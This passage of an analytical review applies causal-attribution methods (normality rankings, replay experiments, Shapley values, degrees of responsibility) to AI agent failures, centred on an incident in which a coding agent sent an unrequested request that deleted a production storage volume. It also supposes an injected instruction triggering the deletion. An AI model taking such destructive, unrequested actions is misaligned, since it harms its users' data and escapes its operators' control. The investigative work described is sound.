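A world, in their sense, is a complete assignment of values to the model's endogenous variables. When an investigator changes a candidate cause, sets the witness variables and finds that the outcome disappears, she has produced what can be called a witness world. Halpern and Hitchcock write s ⪰ s′ if world s is at least as normal as world s′, and they allow some worlds to be incomparable. The ranking does two jobs:

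- **It excludes candidates.** A witness world counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual world.
- **It grades the rest.** The more normal a candidate's best witness world is, the better a cause it is.

"Normal" covers both what usually happens and what laws, policies or proper functioning require. One world is more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value in it and no variable has a less typical one. If each world is more typical than the other in some respect, they can't be ranked unless the modeller has a reason to rank one departure from normal above another.

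The standard example is a fire that needs both a lit match and oxygen. The match is a cause and the oxygen isn't, because a world without the match is at least as normal as the actual one, while a world without oxygen is much less normal. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the oxygen becomes a cause too.

For the deletion, the candidates are the agent's request, the token's authority and the missing confirmation step. Each has a witness world in which only that candidate changes and the volume survives. The verdict then depends on which values are typical:

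| What is normal | Request | Token's authority | Missing confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unrequested deletions; broad tokens; immediate deletion through the API | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Occasional stray requests; narrow tokens; confirmation before deletion | Weaker cause | Stronger cause | Stronger cause |
| No unrequested deletions; narrow tokens; confirmation before deletion | Cause | Cause | Cause |

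The first row resembles Cooper's talk of a "rogue customer AI", and the second is closer to Crane's complaints about Railway. In the second row, sending the request and not sending it are equally typical, so removing the request does not make the world more normal, but narrowing the token's authority does. In the last row, all three departed from a norm, so their witness worlds are incomparable and the method does not rank any of them above the others.

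Ranking the violations can break such ties. Halpern and Hitchcock do this with a scale borrowed from the law. In their example, Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Anne's negligence is the better cause of the fire if Bob merely failed to notice the gasoline, but Bob's malice is the better cause if he acted maliciously. On the same scale, an outsider who planted an instruction to delete the volume would be a better cause than the developer who carelessly left a token in a file.

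The missing confirmation is an omission, and Halpern and Hitchcock show that their normality ranking can represent several views about whether omissions are causes. Someone who treats inaction as always more normal than action will never count an omission as a cause. Others hold that an omission is a cause only if somebody had a duty to act or was expected to. On that view, the missing confirmation is a cause only if Railway's API was supposed to require one.

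Training tends to rank low as a cause because its effect depended on many other conditions. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss an Irish case of 1877 in which a match ignited a cask of rum, the ship burned, its insurer suffered a large loss and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. In their model, the insurer's loss is a better cause of the suicide than the match. The loss needed only the executive's mental instability to lead to the suicide, while the match also needed the rum, other flammable material and the insurance. Similarly, the training needed a credential mismatch and a stray token to lead to a delete request, and the request then needed only the token's authority and the missing confirmation. This argument works only with the 2005 version of the definition, because the argument gives some witness variables values they did not actually have.

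### Whoever picks the norm picks the cause

One objection to the table is that anyone who can choose the norms can choose the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge the worry that their account makes causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. Rosenberg and Glymour think Halpern's discussion of normality compromises the basic idea of his definition.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that actual causation is "the wrong place to look for objectivity". In their view, once somebody has chosen suitable variables, there are objectively correct equations, which the normality ranking does not change. Actual causation is a more specialised notion that people use after the event to assign causal responsibility. They add that people can defend and criticise norms on rational grounds. For example, a lawyer who claims that her client did not cause a harm has to argue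 for the norms behind that claim.

This reply is largely convincing for the deletion. All three rows of the table use the same equations, so people who disagree about the rows can still agree that any one of the three changes would have saved the volume. They disagree only about what each party should have done, and they can argue about that directly.

Halpern and Hitchcock note that a norm such as "don't cause problems" cannot help identify causes, because nobody can tell whether an act violated it without first deciding what the act caused. A rule that an agent must never cause data loss has the same defect. The rule "never send a delete request that the user has not asked for" avoids it, because an investigator can tell whether the agent broke the rule without first deciding what the request caused.

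Another problem with statistical norms is that a company could make a missing safeguard normal by never providing it. Railway's API had always carried out requests immediately, so by that standard the missing delay was normal and not a cause. Judging it by the delay Railway introduced after the incident would be hindsight. But Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and Abdelwahab writes that the company's philosophy has always been that users can undo every action. The missing delay was therefore abnormal by Railway's own standard on 24 April, and counts as a cause.

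## Replay experiments on recorded agent runs

After choosing an alternative, an investigator has to find out how the run would have gone with it. She can do this by replay, which means re-executing a recorded run from a chosen step, with or without a change at that step. It takes less compute to give the log to a language model and ask which step went wrong.

### Asking a model to read the log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well language models can find the cause of a failure by reading the log, without replaying the run. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made its decisive error, which took them 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and they settled these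 cases by discussion. The language models correctly identified at most 53.5% of the agents and 14.2% of the steps.

Newer models find the labelled step more often. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 52.4% of the benchmark's shorter logs, which average nine steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the longer ones, which average 29 steps. The best figures in 2025 were 25.5% and 8.8% respectively. The new percentages are all multiples of 1/63 or 1/28, so Zheng and colleagues probably tested about half of the benchmark, and a single long log changes the result for long logs by 3.6 points. *DeFA* (2026) reports at most 27.2% for step-by-step prompting on all 184 logs.

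Some headline figures count near misses as correct. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the AgentScope tool scores 77.8% on the shorter logs when an answer may be up to three steps off. With that tolerance, guessing the middle step of a nine-step log would be close enough for seven of the nine possible answers. AgentScope's best results for identifying the exact step are 38.1% on the shorter logs and 25.9% on the longer ones.

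Zheng and colleagues asked whether models lack information about the failing step or fail to express it. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on seven small open models. On the shorter logs, a probe on Qwen 7B found the labelled step in 47.6% of cases, while the same model named the right step in 14.3% with the best prompt. They then identified parts of the model that attend to the failing step and used them to influence the parts that write the answer. This raised the accuracy of Qwen 7B's own answers to 30.2%, so part of the difficulty seems to be getting the information out of the model. But only the probes had learned from labelled logs, so they may have learned where in a log the experts tend to place the error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step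 as the main confound in tests of this kind.

The labels are open to doubt. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later actions "to ensure correctness", would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. Read literally, this definition always selects the first mistake in the run, even one that the agent would have recovered from, because the adjustment also removes every later mistake. Bi and colleagues find that the benchmark generally marks the first mistake, and that some logs contain several plausible failure points. The experts also imagined the corrected runs instead of executing them, so a model's score on Who&When measures how often it agrees with the experts' untested counterfactual judgments.

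### Drawing one decision again

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, published in June 2026, tests a counterfactual by running it. At step k, the agent's state s_k consists of the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all messages so far. The agent draws an action a_k from the model's probabilities π(a | s_k), and a tool returns a result o_k, which becomes part of the next state. When the run ends, a function supplied by the investigator scores the outcome between 0 and 1.

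The tool offers five interventions on a step:

- **Resample** draws the action again from the same model in the same state.
- **Action** forces a chosen action.
- **Observation** replaces the tool result.
- **Context** edits the history that the agent reads.
- **Policy** swaps the model from that step onward.

After any of these changes, the agent makes all its later decisions again. Those decisions involve chance, so the investigator reruns them many times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval. Resampling a decision changes only the random draw, so it measures how much the outcome depended on that decision. The reruns use new random numbers, so they estimate the probability of a bad outcome but don't show what would have happened with the original numbers.

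Replay results need careful interpretation. Suppose an agent lists the storage volumes, writes a plan to delete one, and sends the delete request. If it wrote the plan again from the same state, it would choose deletion 30% of the time, whatever happened in the first step. Once it has written the plan, it always carries it out.

| Resampled step | Reruns that end in deletion | Change from the recorded outcome |
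|---|---|---|
| 1. List the volumes | 30% | −70 points |
| 2. Plan the deletion | 30% | −70 points |
| 3. Send the request | 100% | 0 |

Listing the volumes (step 1) had no influence on the deletion, but it appears to matter as much as planning the deletion because resampling step 1 also makes the agent write the plan again. Any early step can show a large effect for the same reason.

Shah's remedy is the "point of commitment" rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the example, this is step 2, the last step at which deciding again could still have saved the volume.

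The rule works less well if the agent has a small chance of changing course later. Suppose that it stops and asks the user in 10% of cases just before sending the request. Resampling step 3 then prevents some deletions, so the rule should select step 3, although the plan made a far greater difference. An effect of 10 percentage points would usually be too small to distinguish from zero with 20 reruns, but it would be clear with several hundred. An investigator could therefore change the selected step from the plan to the request just by doing more reruns. She can avoid this by reporting the effect of every step along with the one that the rule selects.

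### Two steps that cause a failure together

Some failures need two mistakes. Shah tested this on an artificial three-step run that fails only if steps 0 and 1 both go wrong, while step 2 is irrelevant. When the agent redraws either decision, it goes wrong 30% of the time. The probability of failure depends on which recorded decisions the investigator keeps:

| Recorded decisions kept | Probability of failure |
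|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Step 0 or step 1 alone | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

Resampling one step at a time and adding up the effects counts some of the effect twice. Resampling step 0 also redraws step 1, so the probability of failure drops from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling step 1 alone has an effect of 0.70. These add up to 1.61, but the two recorded decisions together raised the probability of failure by only 0.91.

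Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the total without counting anything twice. The method adds the recorded decisions one at a time and notes how much each addition raises the probability of failure. It repeats this for every order and averages the results. If the investigator keeps step 0 first, the probability rises from 0.09 to 0.3. If she keeps it after step 1, the probability rises from 0.3 to 1. Its Shapley value is therefore

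½[(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455.

Step 1 has the same value by symmetry, and the two values add up to 0.91. Shah's tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and close to zero for the irrelevant step. Its estimates add up to 0.909.

This confirms that the estimator works when the answer is known, but an artificial run with three steps is much simpler than a real one. The equal split also depends on averaging over both orders. In the order the steps happened, keeping step 0 adds 0.21 and keeping step 1 adds 0.70. Both splits use the same probabilities, so choosing between them is partly a choice about how to share responsibility.

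The method also requires many reruns. A run with 66 steps has about 7 × 10¹⁹ possible sets of decisions to keep, so Shah's tool samples random orders instead of testing every set. Even one order requires estimating a probability for about 66 sets, which takes more than 1,300 reruns at 20 per set. Shah advises against reusing these estimates between orders because that would make the results look more certain than they are.

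### Correcting a step and rerunning

Other tools look for a change that would have made the run succeed. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose three small corrections for each candidate step of a failed run. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if at least one correction makes the run succeed, and 0 otherwise. This test resembles AC2 with an empty witness, but AC2 covers every possible alternative. A score of 0 may therefore mean only that the model proposed three poor corrections.

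CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on four benchmarks, but it re-executed the corrected runs only on MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks. For the school mathematics, web search and medical browsing benchmarks, it predicted whether each corrected run would succeed. These three benchmarks account for 354 of the repairs, so nearly two-thirds of the repairs depend on untested counterfactuals, as the Who&When labels do. The MBPP figures are also inconsistent, because Bonagiri and colleagues list 947 tasks but report 523 passes and 488 failures, which add up to 1,011.

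A method can also repair a failed run without finding what caused the failure. On MBPP, a simpler method that asks the model to improve its whole answer repaired 80.3% of its failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow. The simpler method made larger changes, and the more of a run a method rewrites, the less a successful repair reveals about any one step.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, used reruns to produce training data. A model that knows the right answer to the task corrects each step of a failed run in turn, starting with the earliest, until a rerun succeeds. The step whose correction led to success is labelled as the error. They also corrupted single steps of successful runs, so they knew where the error was. They used over 2,000 labelled failures to train AgenTracer-8B, a small model that reads logs. On Who&When it outperformed much larger models, including Gemini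 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18%, and its feedback improved existing multi-agent systems' performance by 4.8% to 14.2%.

The feedback result is good evidence that the model is useful, but the labels from failed runs may often mark too early a step, because the agent repeats everything that follows each correction. In the three-step example, a harmless rewording of step 1 would lead to a new plan, and the run would end without a deletion 70% of the time. AgenTracer's procedure would then label step 1, whereas Shah's rule selects step 2.

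*DoVer* (2025) uses the log to form a hypothesis about the failure, edits a plan or message at the suspected step, and resumes the run to test the hypothesis. This takes fewer reruns than testing every step, but it can miss a cause that nobody suspected from the log. Some of its results depend on a language model's judgement of whether the agent carried out the intended change and made progress.

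In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) corrected false claims in an agent's reasoning about proteins, kept everything before the correction unchanged, and reran the rest. If a correction did not work, their system tried others until one succeeded or it reached a limit. They repaired 65 of 141 failed runs this way. Each new attempt could also succeed by luck, so some of the 65 might have succeeded on a second try without any correction.

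Rerunning the agent without changing anything provides a control for replay experiments. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this control in a benchmark built around a simulated online shop, where agents issue refunds, send emails and adjust stock. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues five times from that action and five times from its original action, which serves as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

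Replay experiments need a placebo control because reruns can succeed without any correction. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and kept the agent's own action, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded. At that rate, at least one of three independent reruns would succeed 62% of the time. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points above the placebo, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably.

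A placebo also removes the confound in the three-step example. If the agent keeps its recorded step 1 and makes the later decisions again, it deletes the volume 30% of the time, the same as when it redraws step 1, so step 1 correctly shows no effect. If it keeps the recorded plan, it deletes the volume every time, so the plan shows its full effect of 70 points. This seems better than the point of commitment rule because it measures each step separately and does not depend on finding the latest detectable effect.

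One of Canale and Soulis's runs shows how the same failure can be prevented at any of several steps. The agent failed because its email to a customer was incomplete.

| Proposed change | Models that proposed it | Successes with the change | Successes with the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email (step 43) | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up an order (step 34) | 3 | 1 or 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
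| Change a refund (step 42) | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Rewriting the email worked best, but looking up the right order nine steps earlier also helped. A benchmark that labels only one step as the correct answer would have to mark one of these two steps wrong. Changing the refund gave worse results than rerunning the agent from that point without changes, which produced an acceptable email in three of five attempts.

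Canale and Soulis used a failed run only if the agent also failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. The invented agent from earlier deletes the volume in 4% of runs with the credential mismatch, so its failures would almost never qualify. Their results are therefore about persistent mistakes, and models might be better or worse at diagnosing rare ones.

### The but-for test again

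Changing one step and letting the agent continue is a but-for test. If the outcome changes more often than it does with a placebo, the step made a difference. The step may still have been a cause even if the outcome stays the same, as with the API request, where the agent could have used the command line instead.

To apply the Halpern–Pearl definition to that run, an investigator has to replace the API's success message with an error and also freeze the fallback, for example by disabling the command line during the rerun. But the agent might then find a third route, which she would also have to block. She could instead force the agent to repeat its recorded next action, but that was probably a message reporting that the deletion had worked, which makes no sense after an error. Freezing a variable is easy in a set of equations, but in a real run it can force the agent into behaviour it would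 never show.

Overdetermination is also a problem. Suppose a run fails if either of two independent decisions is wrong, and in the recorded run both were. Suppose also that each is wrong 30% of the time when resampled. Resampling the later decision never prevents the failure, because the earlier mistake is enough to cause it. Resampling the earlier decision also resamples the later one, so the run fails only 51% of the time. Shah's rule would therefore select the earlier decision, although the two differ only in when they happened.

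The two decisions have equal Shapley values of 0.245 because the method also includes reruns in which the agent keeps the later decision or redraws both. Keeping some recorded decisions while changing another is much like freezing a witness at its actual values. But AC2 requires only one suitable witness, whereas a Shapley value averages over all sets of kept decisions, as Urbaniak and colleagues' scores average over sampled witnesses. So a step that matters only in a few unusual combinations can be an actual cause yet have a Shapley value near zero.

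Shapley values for steps also cannot separate the effects of two instructions that the agent read before its first decision, such as a user's request and an injected message. To test each instruction's effect, the investigator has to edit the context.

### Servers, snapshots and real tools

A replay is informative only if it starts from the situation the agent was in. Companies that serve language models to many customers usually cannot guarantee the same answer to a repeated prompt, even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable token. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting. Shah explains that the number of requests a server processes together can change the order of its arithmetic, and therefore the rounding. Shah found that a local model replayed exactly when it processed one request at a time with a fixed seed. For hosted models,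 Shah recommends measuring how often the replayed agent repeats its recorded actions.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that the software around the model can also make a replay differ from the original run. They took snapshots of 24 states in a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed procedure instead of a language model. Five restored copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Restoring that position removed every difference.

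So reruns can be consistent with each other and still fail to reproduce the incident. The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only the outcome would have missed the error. The experiment involved no language model, so it does not show how much such differences would change an agent's decisions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that none of the replay methods they reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay, DoVer and CausalFlow, comes with a measured rate of agreement with the original run. Canale and Soulis do check that every recorded tool result reappears exactly, but they built their simulated shop to be deterministic.

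Editing the agent's history can also create a situation that could never have occurred. Suppose an investigator of the PocketOS deletion replaces the credential error with a successful login but leaves the wrong credentials in place. The agent will get the error again as soon as it uses them. To learn what would have happened without the mismatch, she has to correct the credentials and start the replay before the agent first used them.

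A replacement step can change an agent's behaviour just because it appears to come from a different source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved identical false claims from a model's own reasoning to messages from a user, a tool or a memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A careful test would therefore keep the apparent source the same.

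Tools with real effects are the hardest to replay, because an investigator can't repeatedly delete a customer's database to test what caused the deletion. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real side effects out of scope. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) regard executed interventions as the strongest available evidence of what a step contributed, but note that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services limit this evidence.

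All three limits apply to PocketOS. An investigator would need the full log, the same model and Cursor configuration, and a simulated copy of Railway's API as it was on 24 April, because Railway has since changed it. The simulation would also have to answer requests that the agent never made in the original run, because changing one step can change what the agent does next. If the simulated API returned the wrong error message, the investigator could find a fallback that the real agent would not have used, or miss one that it would have used.

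She can avoid some of this by stopping the replay earlier. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that keeps everything before a decision unchanged, edits the model's input at that point, and compares only the next decision. For the deletion, she could count how often the model generates the delete request with and without a stricter rule in its prompt, without sending any of the requests. This is safe, takes fairly little compute, and directly tests whether the rule would have changed that decision. It cannot show whether the agent would have deleted the volume a few steps later by another route.

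## Degrees of responsibility, tested on constructed incidents

Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, each vote for the winner of an election is a cause of the victory, whether the result is 11–0 or 6–5, although a single voter matters far more in the close election. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern replaced this yes-or-no answer with a number, the degree of responsibility. Later researchers adapted this measure to groups of agents and tested it on constructed incidents, where they could calculate the right answer in advance.

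### Counting the other changes

A cause has a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different for the outcome to depend on that cause. A candidate that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

The delete request at PocketOS has a degree of 1, because the deletion depended on it without any other change (k = 0). In the hypothetical case with two instructions, the deletion depends on the user's request only if the injected instruction is removed. That removal is one change (k = 1), so the request has a degree of 1/2, and so does the injected instruction. After an 11–0 vote, each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result. Each voter for the winner has a degree of 1 after a 6–5 vote and 1/501 after a 1,001–0 vote. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*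 (Halpern, 2014) also compares the 11–0 and 6–5 votes.

Chockler and Halpern used the 2001 definition. For the modified definition, later authors define the degree of responsibility as 1/k, where k is the smallest total number of variables in a cause and its witness. Any six votes together form a cause of an 11–0 victory, so each voter's degree is again 1/6.

The two ways of counting can differ when two agents send competing delete requests and A's arrives first. In the corresponding case of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1/2 by supposing that Billy doesn't throw. But their formula counts only the witness variables whose values change. An investigator could hold fixed the fact that B's request deleted nothing. This changes no value, so A's request would have a degree of 1. To get 1/2, she has to exclude the situation in which only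 B sends a request and it still fails, and Chockler and Halpern do suggest excluding such unreasonable situations. The later method counts every witness variable, changed or not, so it gives 1/2 without that exclusion.

### Blame depends on what a party knew

The degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which accounts for a party's uncertainty. It is the expected degree of responsibility across the situations the party considered possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities.

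Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor can also be fully responsible for a death but not to blame for it, if he did not know that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. They add that legal arguments may depend on what he should have known.

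That distinction matters for the PocketOS token, because Crane says nothing warned him that it could delete volumes. Suppose a founder in his position had thought there was a 10% chance that the token could delete volumes, and a 4% chance that an agent would use it to do so if it could. His degree of blame for storing it would be 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. If he should have known what the token could do, it would be 0.04. Both numbers are small because the definition depends on how likely the harm seemed, not on how bad it would be. Someone who knowingly takes a small risk of a disaster therefore gets a low degree of blame, which is not how people normally use the word.

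The definition is harder to apply to the agent, because it requires the probability that the agent assigned to hitting the production database. The agent later said it had guessed, but it didn't give a probability.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a party's intentions and alternatives. The user who asked for a deletion and the outsider who planted the same instruction therefore have the same degree of responsibility, although only the outsider meant harm. They say Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally also requires comparing it with his alternatives.

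### Degrees are not shares

Several causes can each be decisive for the same outcome, so their degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to one. Shapley values, which the replay experiments used to divide an effect among steps, always add up to the whole effect. For the votes, the table divides the victory among those who voted for the winner.

| Case | Degree of each cause | Sum of degrees | Shapley share of each |
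|---|---|---|---|
| One necessary cause | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Request, token's authority and missing confirmation, all necessary | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Two instructions, each sufficient | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6–5 vote | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 |

An insurer can't use the degrees as percentages to divide a bill. But Shapley shares are the same, half for each of two instructions, whether either was enough on its own or the agent needed both. An engineer needs to distinguish these cases, because removing one instruction would have prevented the deletion only in the second, where each has a degree of 1.

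Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose shares of responsibility that add up to one. A party's share is proportional to its causal contribution, provided it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The causal contribution is the drop in the probability of harm when an investigator removes the party's decisions and leaves the rest alone. Any remaining share falls on institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring.

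This is a but-for test with probabilities, and like the ordinary but-for test, it fails when two instructions are each sufficient. Removing either one leaves the probability of deletion unchanged, so both contributions are zero. The institutions would then bear all the responsibility and the attacker none. Hu and colleagues also have a rule that foreseeable contributors can't escape responsibility, but it applies only to parties with a contribution above zero.

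### Agents that react to one another

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) covers teams of agents that act over several rounds, each seeing only part of the situation. In its framework, only actions can be causes. Each agent has an information state, which contains whatever its next decision depends on. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that the standard definitions of actual causation neglect these states.

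In their first example, an assassin can poison a victim's water at two moments and does so unless the water already contains poison. He poisons it at the first moment, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Preventing the death would require changing what he does at both moments, so under a but-for test that allows sets of actions, the cause is "poisoned the water first and left it alone later". Leaving the water alone is an odd cause of a poisoning, since he did so only because he had already poisoned it. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives the correct answer, the first action alone, by holding the second fixed.

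It does worse on their second example. A bodyguard puts an antidote into either the water or the wine, and an assassin sees where and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the assassin's choice fixed and move the antidote to the wine, the victim survives, so the bodyguard's choice is an actual cause of the death. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so moving the antidote could not have saved the victim. Similarly, if a safety program could lock one of two volumes and an agent deleted whichever one was unlocked, locking the first volume would count as a cause of losing the second.

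Normality doesn't solve this problem. If an investigator dismisses a drink containing both poison and antidote as abnormal, the assassin's act is no longer a cause either.

Triantafyllou and colleagues' own definition starts with a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. The actions in this set that the agent took on the same information in the real and the imagined run form the cause. The others only describe the circumstances under which the cause made a difference. This definition gives the right answer in both examples.

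Language models normally read everything they have done so far, so changing an early step changes the information behind every later one. If an agent makes two independent mistakes, either of which is enough to cause the deletion, both actions have to change to prevent it. But changing the first means the agent would make the second decision on different information. Under the rule, only the first mistake would then count as the cause, which is the same bias as in Shah's rule for choosing a step.

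Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that an agent can lower its own degree of responsibility. An assassin who would poison the water only once has a degree of 1. If he would have tried again, an investigator has to change two of his actions, and his degree falls to 1/2. Retrying after every error would lower a coding agent's degree in the same way. To prevent this, Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own later actions out of the count. The usual degree also depends on only one cause, so they average over all the causes of the outcome. A cause that doesn't involve the agent counts as zero, so an agent involved in more causes tends to get a higher degree.

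To see how often the definitions disagree, they simulated a card game between two teams of two and examined 250 games that one team failed to win. With six cards per player, that team took 12 actions. In at least half of these games, the modified definition treated two or more of the 12 actions as parts of causes when the information rule assigned them to the circumstances. The but-for test did the same with three or more actions in at least half of the games. Correcting such disagreements changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on how the degrees were calculated.

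These percentages are maxima over all the games. The bodyguard problem changed the ordinary Chockler–Halpern degrees in only one of the 250 games. The counts measure departures from rules that Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed themselves, so they show disagreement between definitions more than errors in any of them. The researchers assumed that the investigator knew every agent's policy and all the random factors, and they found causes by exhaustive search.

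### From signed messages to a verdict

*AUDITA*, from August 2026, combines the degree of responsibility with records and replay in one auditing system. It is meant for groups of agents and robots, where the machine's vendor, the operator and the insurer may dispute what happened.

The system first needs evidence that nobody can change without detection. Every message between agents includes its author, its text, a list of the earlier messages the author is acting on, the effect the author intends, and a cryptographic signature. A recorder regularly seals a batch of messages with a code calculated from their contents, so that later edits and deletions can be detected. When an agent cites an earlier message, it admits that it acted because of that message. Ordinary logs contain no such admissions, so an investigator has to infer the links.

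Next, a gate removes every command that never took effect. If a supervisor halted a robot before it carried out a dangerous command, for example, that command is no longer a candidate. The system then applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the remaining messages and to its variables for omissions, and calculates their degrees of responsibility. A party's degree is the highest degree of any of its messages.

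The system reports a cause only if replaying the incident without it lowers the risk of harm by a set margin. As in Shah's replays, this check can be exact for a model that the investigator runs herself, but is only a statistical estimate for a hosted model.

The final report covers which duties each party had, whether it breached them, whether its conduct made a difference, and how much harm followed. A party is culpable only if it breached a duty and has a degree of responsibility above 0. An agent that skipped a required review is therefore not culpable for the harm if its command never took effect. A dispatcher that faithfully passed on a bad order is not culpable either, because it helped cause the harm but breached no duty. A single culprit label would confuse these two cases.

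The formula for degrees has a gap similar to the one that Triantafyllou and colleagues found. Suppose one agent issues ten copies of a harmful command, each sufficient to cause the harm, and all of them take effect. Preventing the harm requires removing all ten, so the agent's degree of responsibility is 1/10, whereas it would have been 1 for a single copy. The developers prove that an agent cannot change its degree by splitting a command into parts that are all needed, but the proof does not cover duplicates.

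### Arithmetic problems and simulated robots

The developers tested the system on two kinds of incident. In the first, language models solved school mathematics problems in a pipeline with a planner, three parallel solvers, an aggregator and a verifier. The aggregator was required to combine the solvers' answers by a declared rule. The developers injected faults and checked the causes by replay. The second kind came from CulpaBench, a benchmark of accidents in a simulated factory with several robots, modelled on 42 public records of real robot accidents. Responsibility error measures the gap between the degrees of responsibility a method reports and the true ones.

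| Method | Error on mathematics pipelines | Average error on CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads the log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| *AUDITA* without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| *AUDITA* with duties | 0.159 | 0.000 |

The version that scored 0.159 had no access to the correct answers to the mathematics problems. A version with access scored 0.170, which is no real difference given the variation between the three sets of incidents.

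Without duties, the system did no better on the pipelines than changing one step at a time, and on CulpaBench it did worse than a language model reading the log. The full system's advantage therefore comes mostly from knowing each agent's duties, which are also part of the true answers. The tables don't include a version of the Shapley method that also cleared every agent that hadn't breached a duty, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining gap is due to the causal analysis. With the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, Shapley values were more accurate than the full system (0.041 against 0.111).

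The comparison with a model judge is also less impressive than it looks. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and newer models are much better at finding the labelled step in failure logs. On Who&When, whose recorded failures can't be replayed, a stripped-down version of the system identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the judge. PocketOS would pose a similar problem because it used a hosted model and had no signed messages.

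Nearly all the harmful pipeline incidents were jointly caused by a solver that made a mistake and an aggregator that let it through. *AUDITA* gives the share as 95–98%, but its own counts are 56 of 57, 43 of 47 (only 91%) and 39 of 41. The pipeline's design partly explains the high share, because an aggregator with a duty to catch a certain kind of error is automatically a but-for cause whenever such an error gets past it. Still, an investigator who names only the solver would miss a second place to fix the system, and many agent systems have a component with a job like the aggregator's. In 58.7% of the Who&When logs, a verifier or orchestrator stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the labelled culprit.

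On CulpaBench, the full system recovered every degree of responsibility exactly in 300 variants of each of five accident types. It was also exact on 579 harmful incidents that mixed these types at random, and on 74 accidents of a type the developers had held back. In those 74, a worker enters a machine during maintenance and nobody has issued the required halt.

These perfect scores show that the system calculates the degrees as intended. The developers computed the true degrees with a program that shares no code with the system, and comparing the two exposed a mistake in how the gate handled halt commands. But both programs use Chockler and Halpern's degrees and the same rule about duties, so their agreement is not evidence that the degree is a good measure of responsibility.

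The accidents also include none of the harder cases. In all of them, removing a harmful message or adding a missing halt can never make the harm more likely. The developers prove that under this condition witnesses are unnecessary and every part of a cause also passes the NESS test. An agent that switches to the command line when its API request fails breaks the condition, because removing the request brings in another cause. CulpaBench's "preemption" accidents contain no such backup. A supervisor has already halted the first command when a later one causes the accident, so without the later command there would have been no accident. The but-for test is therefore enough for these accidents, and changing one step at a time produced no errors on them either.

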